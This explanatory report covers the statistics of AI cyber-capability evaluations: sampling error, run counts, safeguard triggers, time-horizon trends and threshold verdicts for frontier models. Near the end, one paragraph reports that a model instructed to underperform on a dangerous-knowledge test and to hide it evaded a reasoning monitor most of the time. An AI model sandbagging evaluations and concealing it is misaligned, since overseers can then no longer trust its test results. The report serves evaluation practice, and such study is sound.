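Even with correct grading and a model that neither cheats nor refuses, a test can give a different score the next day. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model may find the right password early in one run and get stuck in another. This sampling error is largest when there are few results. Suppose the invented developer's model solved 65 of 100 tasks. If those tasks are a random sample of the hacking tasks that matter, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 74%. If the model solved 13 of 20 tasks, which is also 65%, the range is 41% to 85%.

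These ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives ranges that contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. Statisticians call the method exact because it uses the actual probability of each possible count. Simpler methods approximate those probabilities with a bell curve, which fits small counts badly.

### Three completions or six

AISI usually runs a model ten times on The Last Ones, its simulated corporate network. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs and the later version in 6 of 10. With so few runs, the difference could easily have been luck.

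Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. The two versions completed nine of 20 runs between them. If they were equally good, each of the 167,960 ways to choose nine runs from 20 would be equally likely. In 62,120 of these, one version gets at least six completions and the other at most three. So two equally good versions would produce a gap at least this large 37% of the time (62,120 ÷ 167,960). This is the p-value, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05 before they call a difference statistically significant.

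With so few runs, the test would miss most real improvements, so a p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that the later version was no better. The later version needed 9 completions out of 10 to meet the usual standard of a p-value below 0.05, since 8 would have given 0.07. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 50 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

In AISI's tests, the later version completed Cooling Tower 3 times and the early version never did, which is further evidence of improvement. If both versions had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, the later version succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts across the two ranges and the early version in 3 of 20, a difference with a p-value of 0.08. That makes an improvement more likely, but it is still not conclusive.

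### Three counts for GPT-5.5

Published sources give different counts of how often GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones. The last column of the table compares each count with the later Mythos Preview's 6 of 10.

| Source | GPT-5.5's completions | 95% interval | p-value against 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system card | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% | 0.06 |
| AISI's announcement, as Axios reported it | 2 of 10 | 3–56% | 0.17 |
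| AISI's later post on the pace of progress | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 0.37 |

Anterola and colleagues give the figure as 2 of 10 and cite page 33 of OpenAI's system card, but OpenAI gives 1 of 10 both on that page and in the web version of the card. AISI announced two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), so Anterola and colleagues probably had the right number for that date but cited the wrong source.

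Nobody seems to have explained why the count rose from one to two to three. AISI wrote in a later post that it had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, but it gave no such explanation for GPT-5.5. AISI had access to two versions of GPT-5.5, one of which refused fewer requests, so the counts may come from different versions. AISI may also have run new batches, or reviewed the records and counted some runs differently.

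If the counts come from separate batches, chance could easily explain the differences between them, since comparing 1 of 10 with 3 of 10 gives a p-value of 0.58. If they describe the same ten runs, sampling error can't explain the differences, and somebody changed what counts as a completion. Adding the counts up to 6 of 30 would also be wrong, because the total might include the same runs more than once.

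None of the three counts differs significantly between GPT-5.5 and the later Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions people who think GPT-5.5 is on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, but ten runs of The Last Ones per model are too few to show that the two are equal.

### A gap that luck does not explain

Sandbox Bench gives a much clearer result. OpenAI built it from 22 challenges covering runtimes (which execute programs), parsers (which read files) and proxies (which control outgoing network traffic). GPT-6 Astra broke 10 of the 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.004, so two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about once in 250 tries.

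Because both models attacked the same targets, a paired test is more suitable. It ignores the targets on which the models did equally well and treats each of the others as a coin toss. If the one target that Sol broke was among Astra's ten, the models differed on nine targets, all in Astra's favour, and the p-value is again 0.004 (2 × 0.5⁹). If Sol broke a target that Astra didn't, they differed on eleven, ten of them in Astra's favour, and the p-value is 0.012. In both cases, luck is a poor explanation for the difference. Contamination is also unlikely, since all but one of the flaws were zero-days.

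This is good evidence that Astra is better than Sol at attacking these targets, but much weaker evidence of the size of the difference, because the intervals are wide. The interval for Astra's success rate runs from 24% to 68%, and Sol's from 0.1% to 23%.

The calculation also treats the targets as independent, which they may not be. Astra broke four of the five runtimes, five of the 14 parsers and one of the three proxies. If parsers tend to have similar flaws, one new skill could account for all five parser successes. If the results within each category were completely dependent on each other, OpenAI would have only three independent comparisons. Astra won all three, but with three coin tosses the p-value can't be lower than 0.25. The targets are probably partly dependent, and someone would have to read how Astra broke each one to find out how much.

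A low p-value doesn't make a result important. OpenAI modelled the Sandbox Bench targets on software in its own systems, but says its security doesn't depend on that software because further layers of protection sit behind it. Astra's lead therefore doesn't show that it can defeat a system with all its layers in place.

### When ten failures prove little

For a safety threshold, missing a real improvement may be worse than seeing one that isn't there. A model with a 10% chance of completing an attack on each run will fail ten times in a row 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). After 0 completions in 10 runs, the 95% interval for the success rate extends up to 31%.

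To find out how many runs a developer needs, suppose it wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model whose true rate is 5%. The chance that all n runs fail is 0.95ⁿ, and this has to be no more than 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) = 58.4

The developer therefore needs 59 runs. If all 59 fail, it can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 5%.

The costs in the table assume $85 per run. That is roughly what AISI paid for a run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

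| True success rate | Chance that ten runs all fail | Runs for a 95% chance of a success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 9 | $765 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 | $2,465 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 | $5,015 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 | $25,415 |

A developer that spends millions on training a model can afford 59 runs, though newer models may cost more per run. But extra runs help only if they are independent. If a hacking tool in the test environment is broken, all 59 may fail for the same reason.

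The lowest success rate worth testing for depends on who might use the model. An expert's 20 hours of work on this attack would cost $1,200 at $60 an hour. At $85 per run, a model that succeeds 7% of the time costs about the same per completed attack. Below that rate the expert would be cheaper, but an attacker who can't find or trust an expert may still use the model.

Anterola and colleagues list the success rates of three older models as below 5%, based on 0 completions in 15 runs for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0 in 10 each for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. These counts are too small to support that figure, since even 0 of 15 is compatible with a rate of up to 22%. Only five of the 15 runs in AISI's data went beyond 10 million tokens, and the others were too short for any model to have finished the range. The useful count is therefore 0 of 5, which is compatible with a rate of up to 52%.

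The number of steps completed helps narrow down the completion rate. A model that finished half its runs would average at least 16 of the 32 steps over many runs, but Opus 4.5 averaged 11. Its true completion rate is therefore probably much lower than 52%, and may well be below 5%, although the completion counts alone don't show this. By July 2026, AISI was giving each model ten runs at the full budget.

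### A trigger at the first completion

Anterola and colleagues propose that a developer should have to add safeguards when the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval for the completion rate on The Last Ones is above zero. They chose this bound so that the decision wouldn't depend on a single noisy run. The developer would fix the number of runs in advance and give every run the same agent software and a budget of 100 million tokens.

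The bound doesn't achieve this. For one completion in n runs, the lower end is the success rate L at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of completing at least one run:

1 − (1 − L)ⁿ = 0.025, so L = 1 − 0.975^(1/n)

L is 0.25% with ten runs and 0.0025% with 1,000 runs. It never reaches zero, because a model with a success rate of exactly zero would never complete a run. With no completions, the lower end is zero by definition. The rule is therefore the same as "at least one completion", even at a confidence level of 99.9%.

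The simpler rule still makes sense as an early warning. If the record shows a genuine attack without shortcuts, one completion proves that the model can do it under the test conditions. Anterola and colleagues prefer this rule to a minimum rate such as 5% because a company can always dispute the choice of 5%, and because no model released before 2026 had completed the range. They intend it as the lowest of several levels, with separate ones for finding vulnerabilities and for breaking into hardened targets.

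The table shows how often a set of ten runs would set off the trigger if the developer required one, two or three completions. Three completions is the smallest number that puts the lower end of the interval above 5%.

| True success rate | At least one | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 40% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 65% | 26% | 7% |
| 30% | 97% | 85% | 62% |
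| 60% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 99% |

If the trigger were three completions, a model that succeeds on 30% of attempts would have a 38% chance of being missed, which is far too high for a warning. The decision on GPT-5.5, whose count is disputed, would also depend on which published count is used, since only AISI's latest would lead to safeguards. All three published counts lead to safeguards if the trigger is one completion.

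A trigger of one completion causes more false alarms, which here means safeguards for a model that rarely succeeds. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, would set it off, because it reportedly completed the whole attack in The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, found it significantly below the most recent frontier models, including on that test. Setting off the trigger still seems right, because Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights within two weeks of release. Once the weights are public, the restrictions that work for an online service can't be imposed, and anyone who downloads the model can run it hundreds of times.

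The rule's weakness is that a developer can reduce the chance of setting off the trigger by running fewer tests. A model with a 5% success rate sets off the trigger 23% of the time in five runs, 40% in ten and 95% in 59. Anterola and colleagues require a fixed number of runs but don't say what it should be, so a company could choose five and still comply. A common threshold should specify the number. Fifty-nine would be reasonable, and a capable model would rarely need that many, because the developer can stop at the first completion. A model with a 30% success rate would take about three runs on average.

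A looser rule would require safeguards unless the developer can show that the success rate is below 5%. The developer would then need 59 runs with no completions, so running fewer tests would no longer help it. But a model with a true rate of 1% would fail this requirement 45% of the time, so many fairly weak models would get safeguards they may not need. This rule is better suited to irreversible decisions, such as publishing the weights.

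### Tasks that resemble one another

Running The Last Ones 59 times gives a good estimate of how often a model completes it, but says little about how the model would do on other networks because, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, the whole range is a single task. Its network might happen to contain the kinds of flaw that one model is good at finding. For this reason, AISI treats comparisons based on its ranges as weaker evidence than those based on its larger set of short tasks.

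When a test has many tasks, its score varies both because the model's runs differ and because the testers could have chosen other tasks. For T tasks with R runs each, the variance of the average score is roughly:

(variance between tasks ÷ T) + (variance between runs ÷ (T × R))

Running each task more times reduces only the error that comes from variation between runs of the same task. Suppose the variance is 0.09 between tasks and 0.12 between runs of the same task. With 20 tasks and one run each, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. Five runs per task reduce it to 15 points, and 100 runs per task reduce it only to 13. Running 80 tasks once each reduces it to 10 points and takes less computing than running 20 tasks five times each.

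Whether variation from the choice of tasks matters depends on the claim. If a developer has promised to add safeguards once its model scores 70% on a particular test, the tasks are fixed and only the variation between runs counts. If it wants to conclude that its model is bad at hacking in general, it has to include both kinds of variation.

Margins of error can be large, as in AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 on expert-level tasks. OpenAI's card reports that GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of them within five attempts, plus or minus 12.9 points, compared with 71.4% plus or minus 19.8 for GPT-5.4. These figures match 19 and 15 solved tasks out of 21, so the 19-point lead comes from only four tasks. Even if GPT-5.5 solved everything that GPT-5.4 did and four more, the paired test gives a p-value of 0.13. The upper end of GPT-5.5's range is an impossible 103% because the bell-curve method doesn't work so close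 to the maximum. The exact interval is 70% to 99%.

Average success rates can show a difference that pass@k misses. Of the ten attacks in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, Astra solved nine at least once and Sol solved six, a gap that could easily be chance. But Astra's average success rate was 59%, against 27% for Sol. Irregular's larger FrontierCyber test leaves little doubt that Astra is the stronger model. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. If the challenges were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a million times.

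A test is less informative than its size suggests when its tasks come in clusters, as they often do. OpenAI reports that SRE-Bench's 262 tasks come from only 19 programs, or about 14 versions of each. A model that solves one version will probably solve the others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of tasks by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of tasks per cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 7.4, and the 262 tasks give about as much information as 35 independent ones. The margin of error on Astra's score of 88% then grows from 4 points to 11. Chance would still be an unlikely explanation for Astra's 32-point lead over Sol, but it could explain a lead of five points.

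A developer can also estimate the error by resampling, as AISI does for its time horizons. AISI draws a random set of its tasks, allowing repeats, then draws runs of each task in the same way and recalculates the result. It does this 1,000 times, and the spread of the results reflects both the choice of tasks and chance variation between runs. For a test like SRE-Bench, the developer should draw whole programs first, or 14 versions of one program will count as 14 separate pieces of evidence.

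### What to settle before the first run

All these calculations assume that the developer would have reported the result whatever it was. Suppose a model has a 10% success rate and the trigger is one completion in ten runs. The model has a 35% chance of completing none of the ten and staying below the trigger. If the developer can find a reason to discard a batch that reaches the trigger and run another, the chance of reporting a result below it rises to 58%.

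The developer should therefore fix in advance both the number of runs and the reasons for excluding a run, such as a crashed server. Someone who doesn't know whether the run succeeded should decide whether a reason applies. If the developer may add runs, it should say in advance when it will do so, and it should count every run, including those in the first batch. It should also publish each run's date, model version and outcome. Readers could have used such a list to trace GPT-5.5's three counts in a few minutes.

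The developer also has to name in advance the comparison that matters most and how it will group similar tasks. If it compares two equally good models on 20 independent tests, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05. Without a main comparison named in advance, it could present that result as proof of progress, or the remaining results as proof that nothing has changed.

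## Comparing the result with the trend

GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on Sandbox Bench by more than luck can explain, but new models are usually better than old ones. To tell whether an improvement is unusually large, testers need a measure that can keep rising for years and a record of how fast it has risen. A percentage score stops at 100%, so testers usually use the time horizon instead.

METR introduced the time horizon measure for software work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning it had a 50% chance of completing tasks that took people that long. The leading models' time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. AISI and several independent researchers have since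 applied the method to hacking.

### How to make a time horizon

1. Estimate how long each task takes a human expert. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its short hacking tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.
2. Run each model on all the tasks under the same conditions. AISI uses simple agent software and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task.
3. Fit a curve that relates each model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length. The logarithm makes the step from 10 minutes to 20 count as much as the step from five hours to ten.
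4. Read off the length at which the curve passes through the chosen success rate. AISI concentrates on 80%.
5. Plot the results against time and fit an exponential curve through the models that were the most capable at each date.

METR's method uses a logistic curve for the third step. If t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, the chance of success is:

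p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Setting p to 80% gives the 80% time horizon, which is h ÷ 4^(1/b). Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success on tasks of 64 minutes, and b is 1. Its chance is 33% on tasks twice as long and 80% on tasks of 16 minutes. Its time horizon is therefore 64 minutes at a 50% success rate and 16 minutes at 80%, so a threshold written in hours must include the success rate.

AISI gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it estimates would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies only under the token cap and to tasks like AISI's, which are self-contained exercises such as reverse engineering and breaking into websites.

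For the last step, if H₀ is the time horizon at the start and D is the doubling time in months, the trend after m months is:

H = H₀ × 2^(m ÷ D)

### AISI's doubling times

In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months at 80% success, measured from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

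The two rates soon give very different forecasts. A time horizon of 16 minutes grows to about 27 minutes in six months if it doubles every eight months, and to about 39 minutes if it doubles every 4.7 months. A new model that reached 39 minutes after those six months would be on the faster trend but about four months ahead of the slower one. "Above trend" therefore means little unless the tester says which trend, and the tester should choose the trend before the new result arrives. AISI's comparison meets this standard because AISI had estimated both rates before it tested either model.

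AISI also checked whether the faster rate depended on any single model. When it left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the six-month forecast stayed between 37 and 44 minutes. This suggests that the rate doesn't depend heavily on any one model, but the check can't reveal a fault in the tasks, because all the models did the same ones.

Such a fault is most likely in the long tasks. Only six of AISI's tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for these six. Suppose the leading models' time horizon really rose from 15 minutes to four hours over 20 months, which is four doublings, or one every five months. If the experts' estimates were right for short tasks but double the true time for long ones, the final time horizon would appear to be eight hours and the doubling time would appear to be four months.

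The estimated doubling time also depends on the start date used. AISI's post doesn't include a start date for the eight-month estimate, so part of the apparent acceleration could come from starting the later estimate in late 2024, when progress had already sped up.

### What other groups found

Peters's *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (mid-2025) applied METR's method to five hacking benchmarks, with tasks that would take experts between half a second and 25 hours. The best models had a 50% time horizon of six minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every five months. Peters's *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) acknowledged the weaknesses. Each model had one attempt per task, most of the human times were estimates made with AI help, and all the longer tasks were CTF challenges.

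Lyptus Research followed this up with a larger study of 291 tasks, for which it recruited ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, had a 50% time horizon of about three hours.

| Measurement | Starting point | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
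| AISI, November 2025 | Not stated | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Peters, 2025 | About 2020 | 50% | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research | 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| METR, software tasks | 2019 | 50% | About 7 months |
| METR's software data, as AISI calculated it | Late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |

All the estimates that start in 2024 fall between four and six months. The agreement between AISI and METR is useful because they use different tasks, although software engineering is a broader skill than hacking. Adding Mythos Preview shortens the METR figure only slightly, to four months. However, METR's latest measurements are a poor check because its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating.

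The time horizons are much harder to compare than the doubling times, because the groups measure them against different people. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) used the times of the top 1% of human teams in a hacking competition. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* defines a "hacking horizon" by how long a task would take a top professional team of five. If one group's experts are twice as fast as another's on every task, its time horizons will be half as long but will double just as quickly.

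Token budgets matter even more. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million, which equals ten months of progress at a doubling time of 5.7 months. On a chart of models tested with two million tokens, the 10.5-hour result would look like a dramatic break from the trend, but only because of the larger budget.

### How far above the line counts as a break

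About half of all models will be above any line fitted through the middle of them, so a model that lands a little above it is nothing special. To count as a break, the gap has to be larger than the usual errors would produce. The new model's measurement may be off, models normally scatter around the line, and the line itself is uncertain. It is convenient to measure all of these in doublings, because the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, 95% of ordinary models will land within this distance of the forecast:

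1.96 × √(measurement error² + scatter² + trend error²)

With invented errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 doublings, the distance is 1.3 doublings, or a factor of about 2.5. The normal range around the 39-minute forecast would then run from 16 minutes to 96. A model that scored 16 minutes would be no better than the one that reached 16 minutes six months earlier, but it still would not be clear evidence of a slowdown. A model would have to be more than six months ahead of schedule before the tester could call it a break from the trend with much confidence.

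The slower, eight-month trend forecasts 27 minutes, and the same errors put the top of its range at 67 minutes. A result of 80 minutes would be above the range for the eight-month trend but not for the 4.7-month one.

Among 20 ordinary models, there is a 40% chance that at least one lands above the upper limit, so two in a row above it are much better evidence than one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out in the same month from different companies, so lucky measurements are unlikely to explain why both were above trend. But both results come from AISI's test, and if its six long tasks happen to suit recent models, both are too high for the same reason.

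### Why the newest results are lower bounds

A time horizon is easiest to measure when the model succeeds on most of the short tasks and fails on most of the long ones, because its success rate must then fall somewhere between them. AISI had no such drop to fit for Mythos Preview, which completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with the token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the cap.

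If a model never fails on a 12-hour task, a curve that starts to fall at 20 hours fits the results about as well as one that starts to fall at 200 hours. The data can rule out short time horizons but not long ones, which is why AISI's error bars for these two models extend so far upwards.

The lower bound is also less certain than perfect scores suggest. Suppose a model could do 80% of the hacking tasks that take experts between eight and 12 hours. If AISI picked six such tasks at random, the model would have a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of doing all six. Only testing on more long tasks would make the bound more certain, and measuring the human time for each one, rather than guessing it, takes an expert a working day or more.

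A developer should report a result of this kind as "at least" some number of hours. If the developer treated this lower bound as the actual time horizon, every later model would get the same figure and progress would seem to have stopped.

### Mythos Preview's lead

Epoch AI avoided the problem by combining about 15 benchmarks into a single index, the Cyber-ECI, which estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model on one scale. The index can compare models that took different tests, and adding a harder benchmark can separate models that both score near the top of the old ones. Chauvin and colleagues, who published the analysis in June 2026, found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (one to five months).

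A seven-month lead is large. If the same lead applied to time horizons that double every 4.7 months, Mythos Preview's time horizon would be 2.8 times as long as the trend implied, with an interval from 1.6 to nearly seven times. But the index includes AISI's short tasks and ranges, so it is only partly independent of AISI's finding.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 comes from tests where scores were not yet close to the maximum, including ExploitGym and ExploitBench. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports ExploitBench scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for GPT-5.5. The two models had looked about equal on older benchmarks such as Cybench because both scored close to the maximum. Some early comparisons had also used a weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which really was about as good as GPT-5.5.

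In most of these benchmarks, the model receives a description of a flaw and must write an exploit, so the index mainly measures exploit development. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code, so it looked at published vulnerabilities instead. Anthropic had given selected companies early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. In May 2026, 21 notable organisations published 262% more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. For June, Epoch AI counted around 1,500 from notable organisations, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

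The timing fits a large improvement in the model, but Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using it. A company that spends far more on looking for flaws will find more of them, even with last year's model. The security start-up AISLE says some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw is easier than finding it unprompted, so this evidence is weaker than it first seems.

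The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one more vulnerability, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

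Settling the question would require giving an older model and Mythos Preview the same budget on the same unexamined code and having experts check what each found. The answer matters for OpenAI's thresholds because they mention both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A model seven months ahead of the trend on exploits could be on trend for discovery, and a single figure for "hacking ability" would not show the difference.

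### A jump or a steeper trend

A model can be above trend even if the trend hasn't changed. One company may have had an unusually good idea, after which progress continues at the old pace from a higher level. Or progress may have become permanently faster, and the first new model looks the same in both cases.

The table continues the example that starts at 16 minutes. The new model arrives after six months and is seven months ahead of the 4.7-month trend.

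| | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| The old trend continues | 39 minutes | 94 minutes |
| One jump, then the old pace | 109 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| A new trend, doubling every 2.2 months | 109 minutes | 12.3 hours |

After a year, the last two rows differ by a factor of 2.8, only slightly more than the 2.5 that ordinary error could produce. One more model might just be enough to tell a jump from a faster trend, but two or three would be safer. AISI's short tasks couldn't distinguish the two in this example, because the faster trend would already have passed the longest task.

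In May 2026 AISI said it was unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a one-off break from the earlier trend or part of a new one. In July it said they were among the largest jumps it had seen since it began testing. AISI does not appear to have published a new doubling time since then, and its strongest later evidence comes from a different kind of test.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had both done so. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

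This forecast was made in advance about a named test, and it was wrong. According to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, progress also exceeded AISI's forecasts, even though AISI revised them upwards throughout 2026. Forecasters who repeatedly underestimate progress are probably assuming too slow a trend. If they had the trend right, some of their errors would be overestimates.

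However, Zero Energy was easier than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a badly configured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. This mistake may explain some of the forecast's error. It is less likely to explain the gap between the models, since Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

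That gap is hard to reconcile with steady growth. Sol came out in July, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, and GPT-6 Astra in early September. In two months, a time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows by a factor of 1.34. On the logistic curve from the earlier example, with b equal to 1, that would raise a 5% chance of success on a given task to about 7%. Going from no successes to 11 out of 11 would take a much larger increase, unless success on the range depends on one or two skills that Astra has and Sol lacks. One range isn't enough to rule that out, and AISI doesn't use its ranges to estimate time horizons because it has too few.

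The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as seeing "no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down". Another large improvement followed the April jump within five months, which suggests a steeper trend more than a single jump, but doesn't establish a new doubling time. A developer that needs a doubling time to set its safety margin would be unwise to assume one longer than four months, and should also test the margin against two months.

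### How near the threshold is

Neither the size of a jump nor the steepness of the trend determines whether a model is dangerous. Suppose two developers believe that the dangerous ability begins at an 80% time horizon of eight hours. Each releases a new model three months after its last, and the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months.

| | Last model | Trend after 3 months | New model | Eight-hour threshold |
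|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 6 hours | 9.3 hours | 9.3 hours | Crossed |
| Second developer | 30 minutes | 47 minutes | 3 hours | Not reached |

The first developer's model is exactly where everyone expected it to be, and it needs stronger safeguards. The second developer's model is nine months ahead of schedule and still well below the threshold. Its developer has a different problem, which is that it has much less time left than it thought. The remaining time is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still to go:

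months left = D × log₂(threshold ÷ current time horizon)

The time horizon must double 1.4 times to grow from three hours to eight. That would take 6.7 months at the old pace, but only about three months if the time horizon now doubles every 2.2 months. Before the new model arrived, the developer would have expected growth from 47 minutes to eight hours to take almost 16 months.

Published results include a model above the trend but below a threshold, and a weaker model that would cross one. GPT-5.5 was well above AISI's trends, yet OpenAI classed it as High, not Critical. In August 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had assessed all its earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.6 Sol, as below Critical. Kimi K3 was significantly behind the leading models, but its one completion of The Last Ones would set off the trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose.

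A result below the trend is little reassurance when a model's weights are published, because nobody can restrict who uses the model. AISI found in July that the best such model, GLM-5.2, trailed the leading closed models by four months on short tasks and seven months on ranges. A model with that lag will reach any fixed threshold a few months after the leaders do.

Anterola and colleagues propose using a break in the trend as a threshold for a different risk, AI that automates AI research. They would measure progress, fix a baseline trend and check whether a new model breaks it. This suits AI research because faster progress is itself the danger. In hacking, the danger is what attackers can do with a model, and an equally capable model helps them just as much whether or not it fits the trend.

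The formula for the months left also needs a threshold in hours, and no developer has written one. A model with a long time horizon on AISI's tasks may still lack the ability that a threshold describes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's average success rate was 100% on the company's challenges in network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94% and 85% for Sol. On evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. GPT-5.2 Thinking had scored 53% on Irregular's evasion challenges months earlier, so that skill has hardly changed. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

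If staying hidden is the main limit on the attack a developer is worried about, the relevant trend is the one for evasion, which is flat on these figures. One new technique could still change that, as the models' sudden success on Zero Energy suggests. The developer should therefore separately track each skill that its threshold requires, and estimate the time left before the threshold is reached from the skill that is furthest behind.

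## Deciding whether the threshold has been reached

A trend can show roughly when models are likely to reach a threshold, but somebody still has to decide whether a particular model has reached it. There are three possible verdicts.

| Verdict | Evidence it needs | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Not reached | Failure on tasks easier than the threshold describes, after serious elicitation and enough runs | Existing safeguards stay in place, and the developer tests the next model |
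| Cannot be ruled out | Results too good to support "not reached", but with a gap in the evidence for some part of the definition | The same safeguards as for "reached", while testers try to close the gap |
| Reached | A documented success for each part of the definition | The safeguards that the developer promised |

"Not reached" is the hardest verdict to support, because one success can prove that a model has an ability, while a failure may only mean that the test was poor. Instead of running the test, a developer can sometimes compare the model with another that it has already judged to be below the threshold. OpenAI skipped its biology tests for Critical ability on GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model, because Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every biology test for the lower High threshold. This is reasonable as long as OpenAI was right that Sol is below Critical.

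Test failures are also getting harder to trust, because a model may be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. The result doesn't show that Astra would do this without being told to, but a developer can no longer count on catching a model that does.

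"Cannot be ruled out" is the vaguest verdict, because a developer could give it whether it thinks the model has a 5% or an 80% chance of having the ability. OpenAI's biology assessment of Astra is a typical case. Astra scored above the trigger on three of the four tests for High, so as a precaution the company treated it as High, and said that laboratory studies might eventually change that conclusion.

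### Who decides, and who has to prove what

At OpenAI, the test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. Under the company's April 2025 framework, the group can find that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research. The company's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendations, a committee of the board oversees the process, and nobody outside the company has a vote.

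The framework doesn't list "cannot be ruled out" among the group's options, although the list isn't exhaustive. It therefore doesn't specify what must happen after that verdict. OpenAI has treated models in doubt as if they had crossed the threshold, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a model is below the threshold.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues for extending the same principle to training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". On 30 November the company called on all leading developers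 to show that they have adequate safeguards before they cross each new capability threshold, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*.

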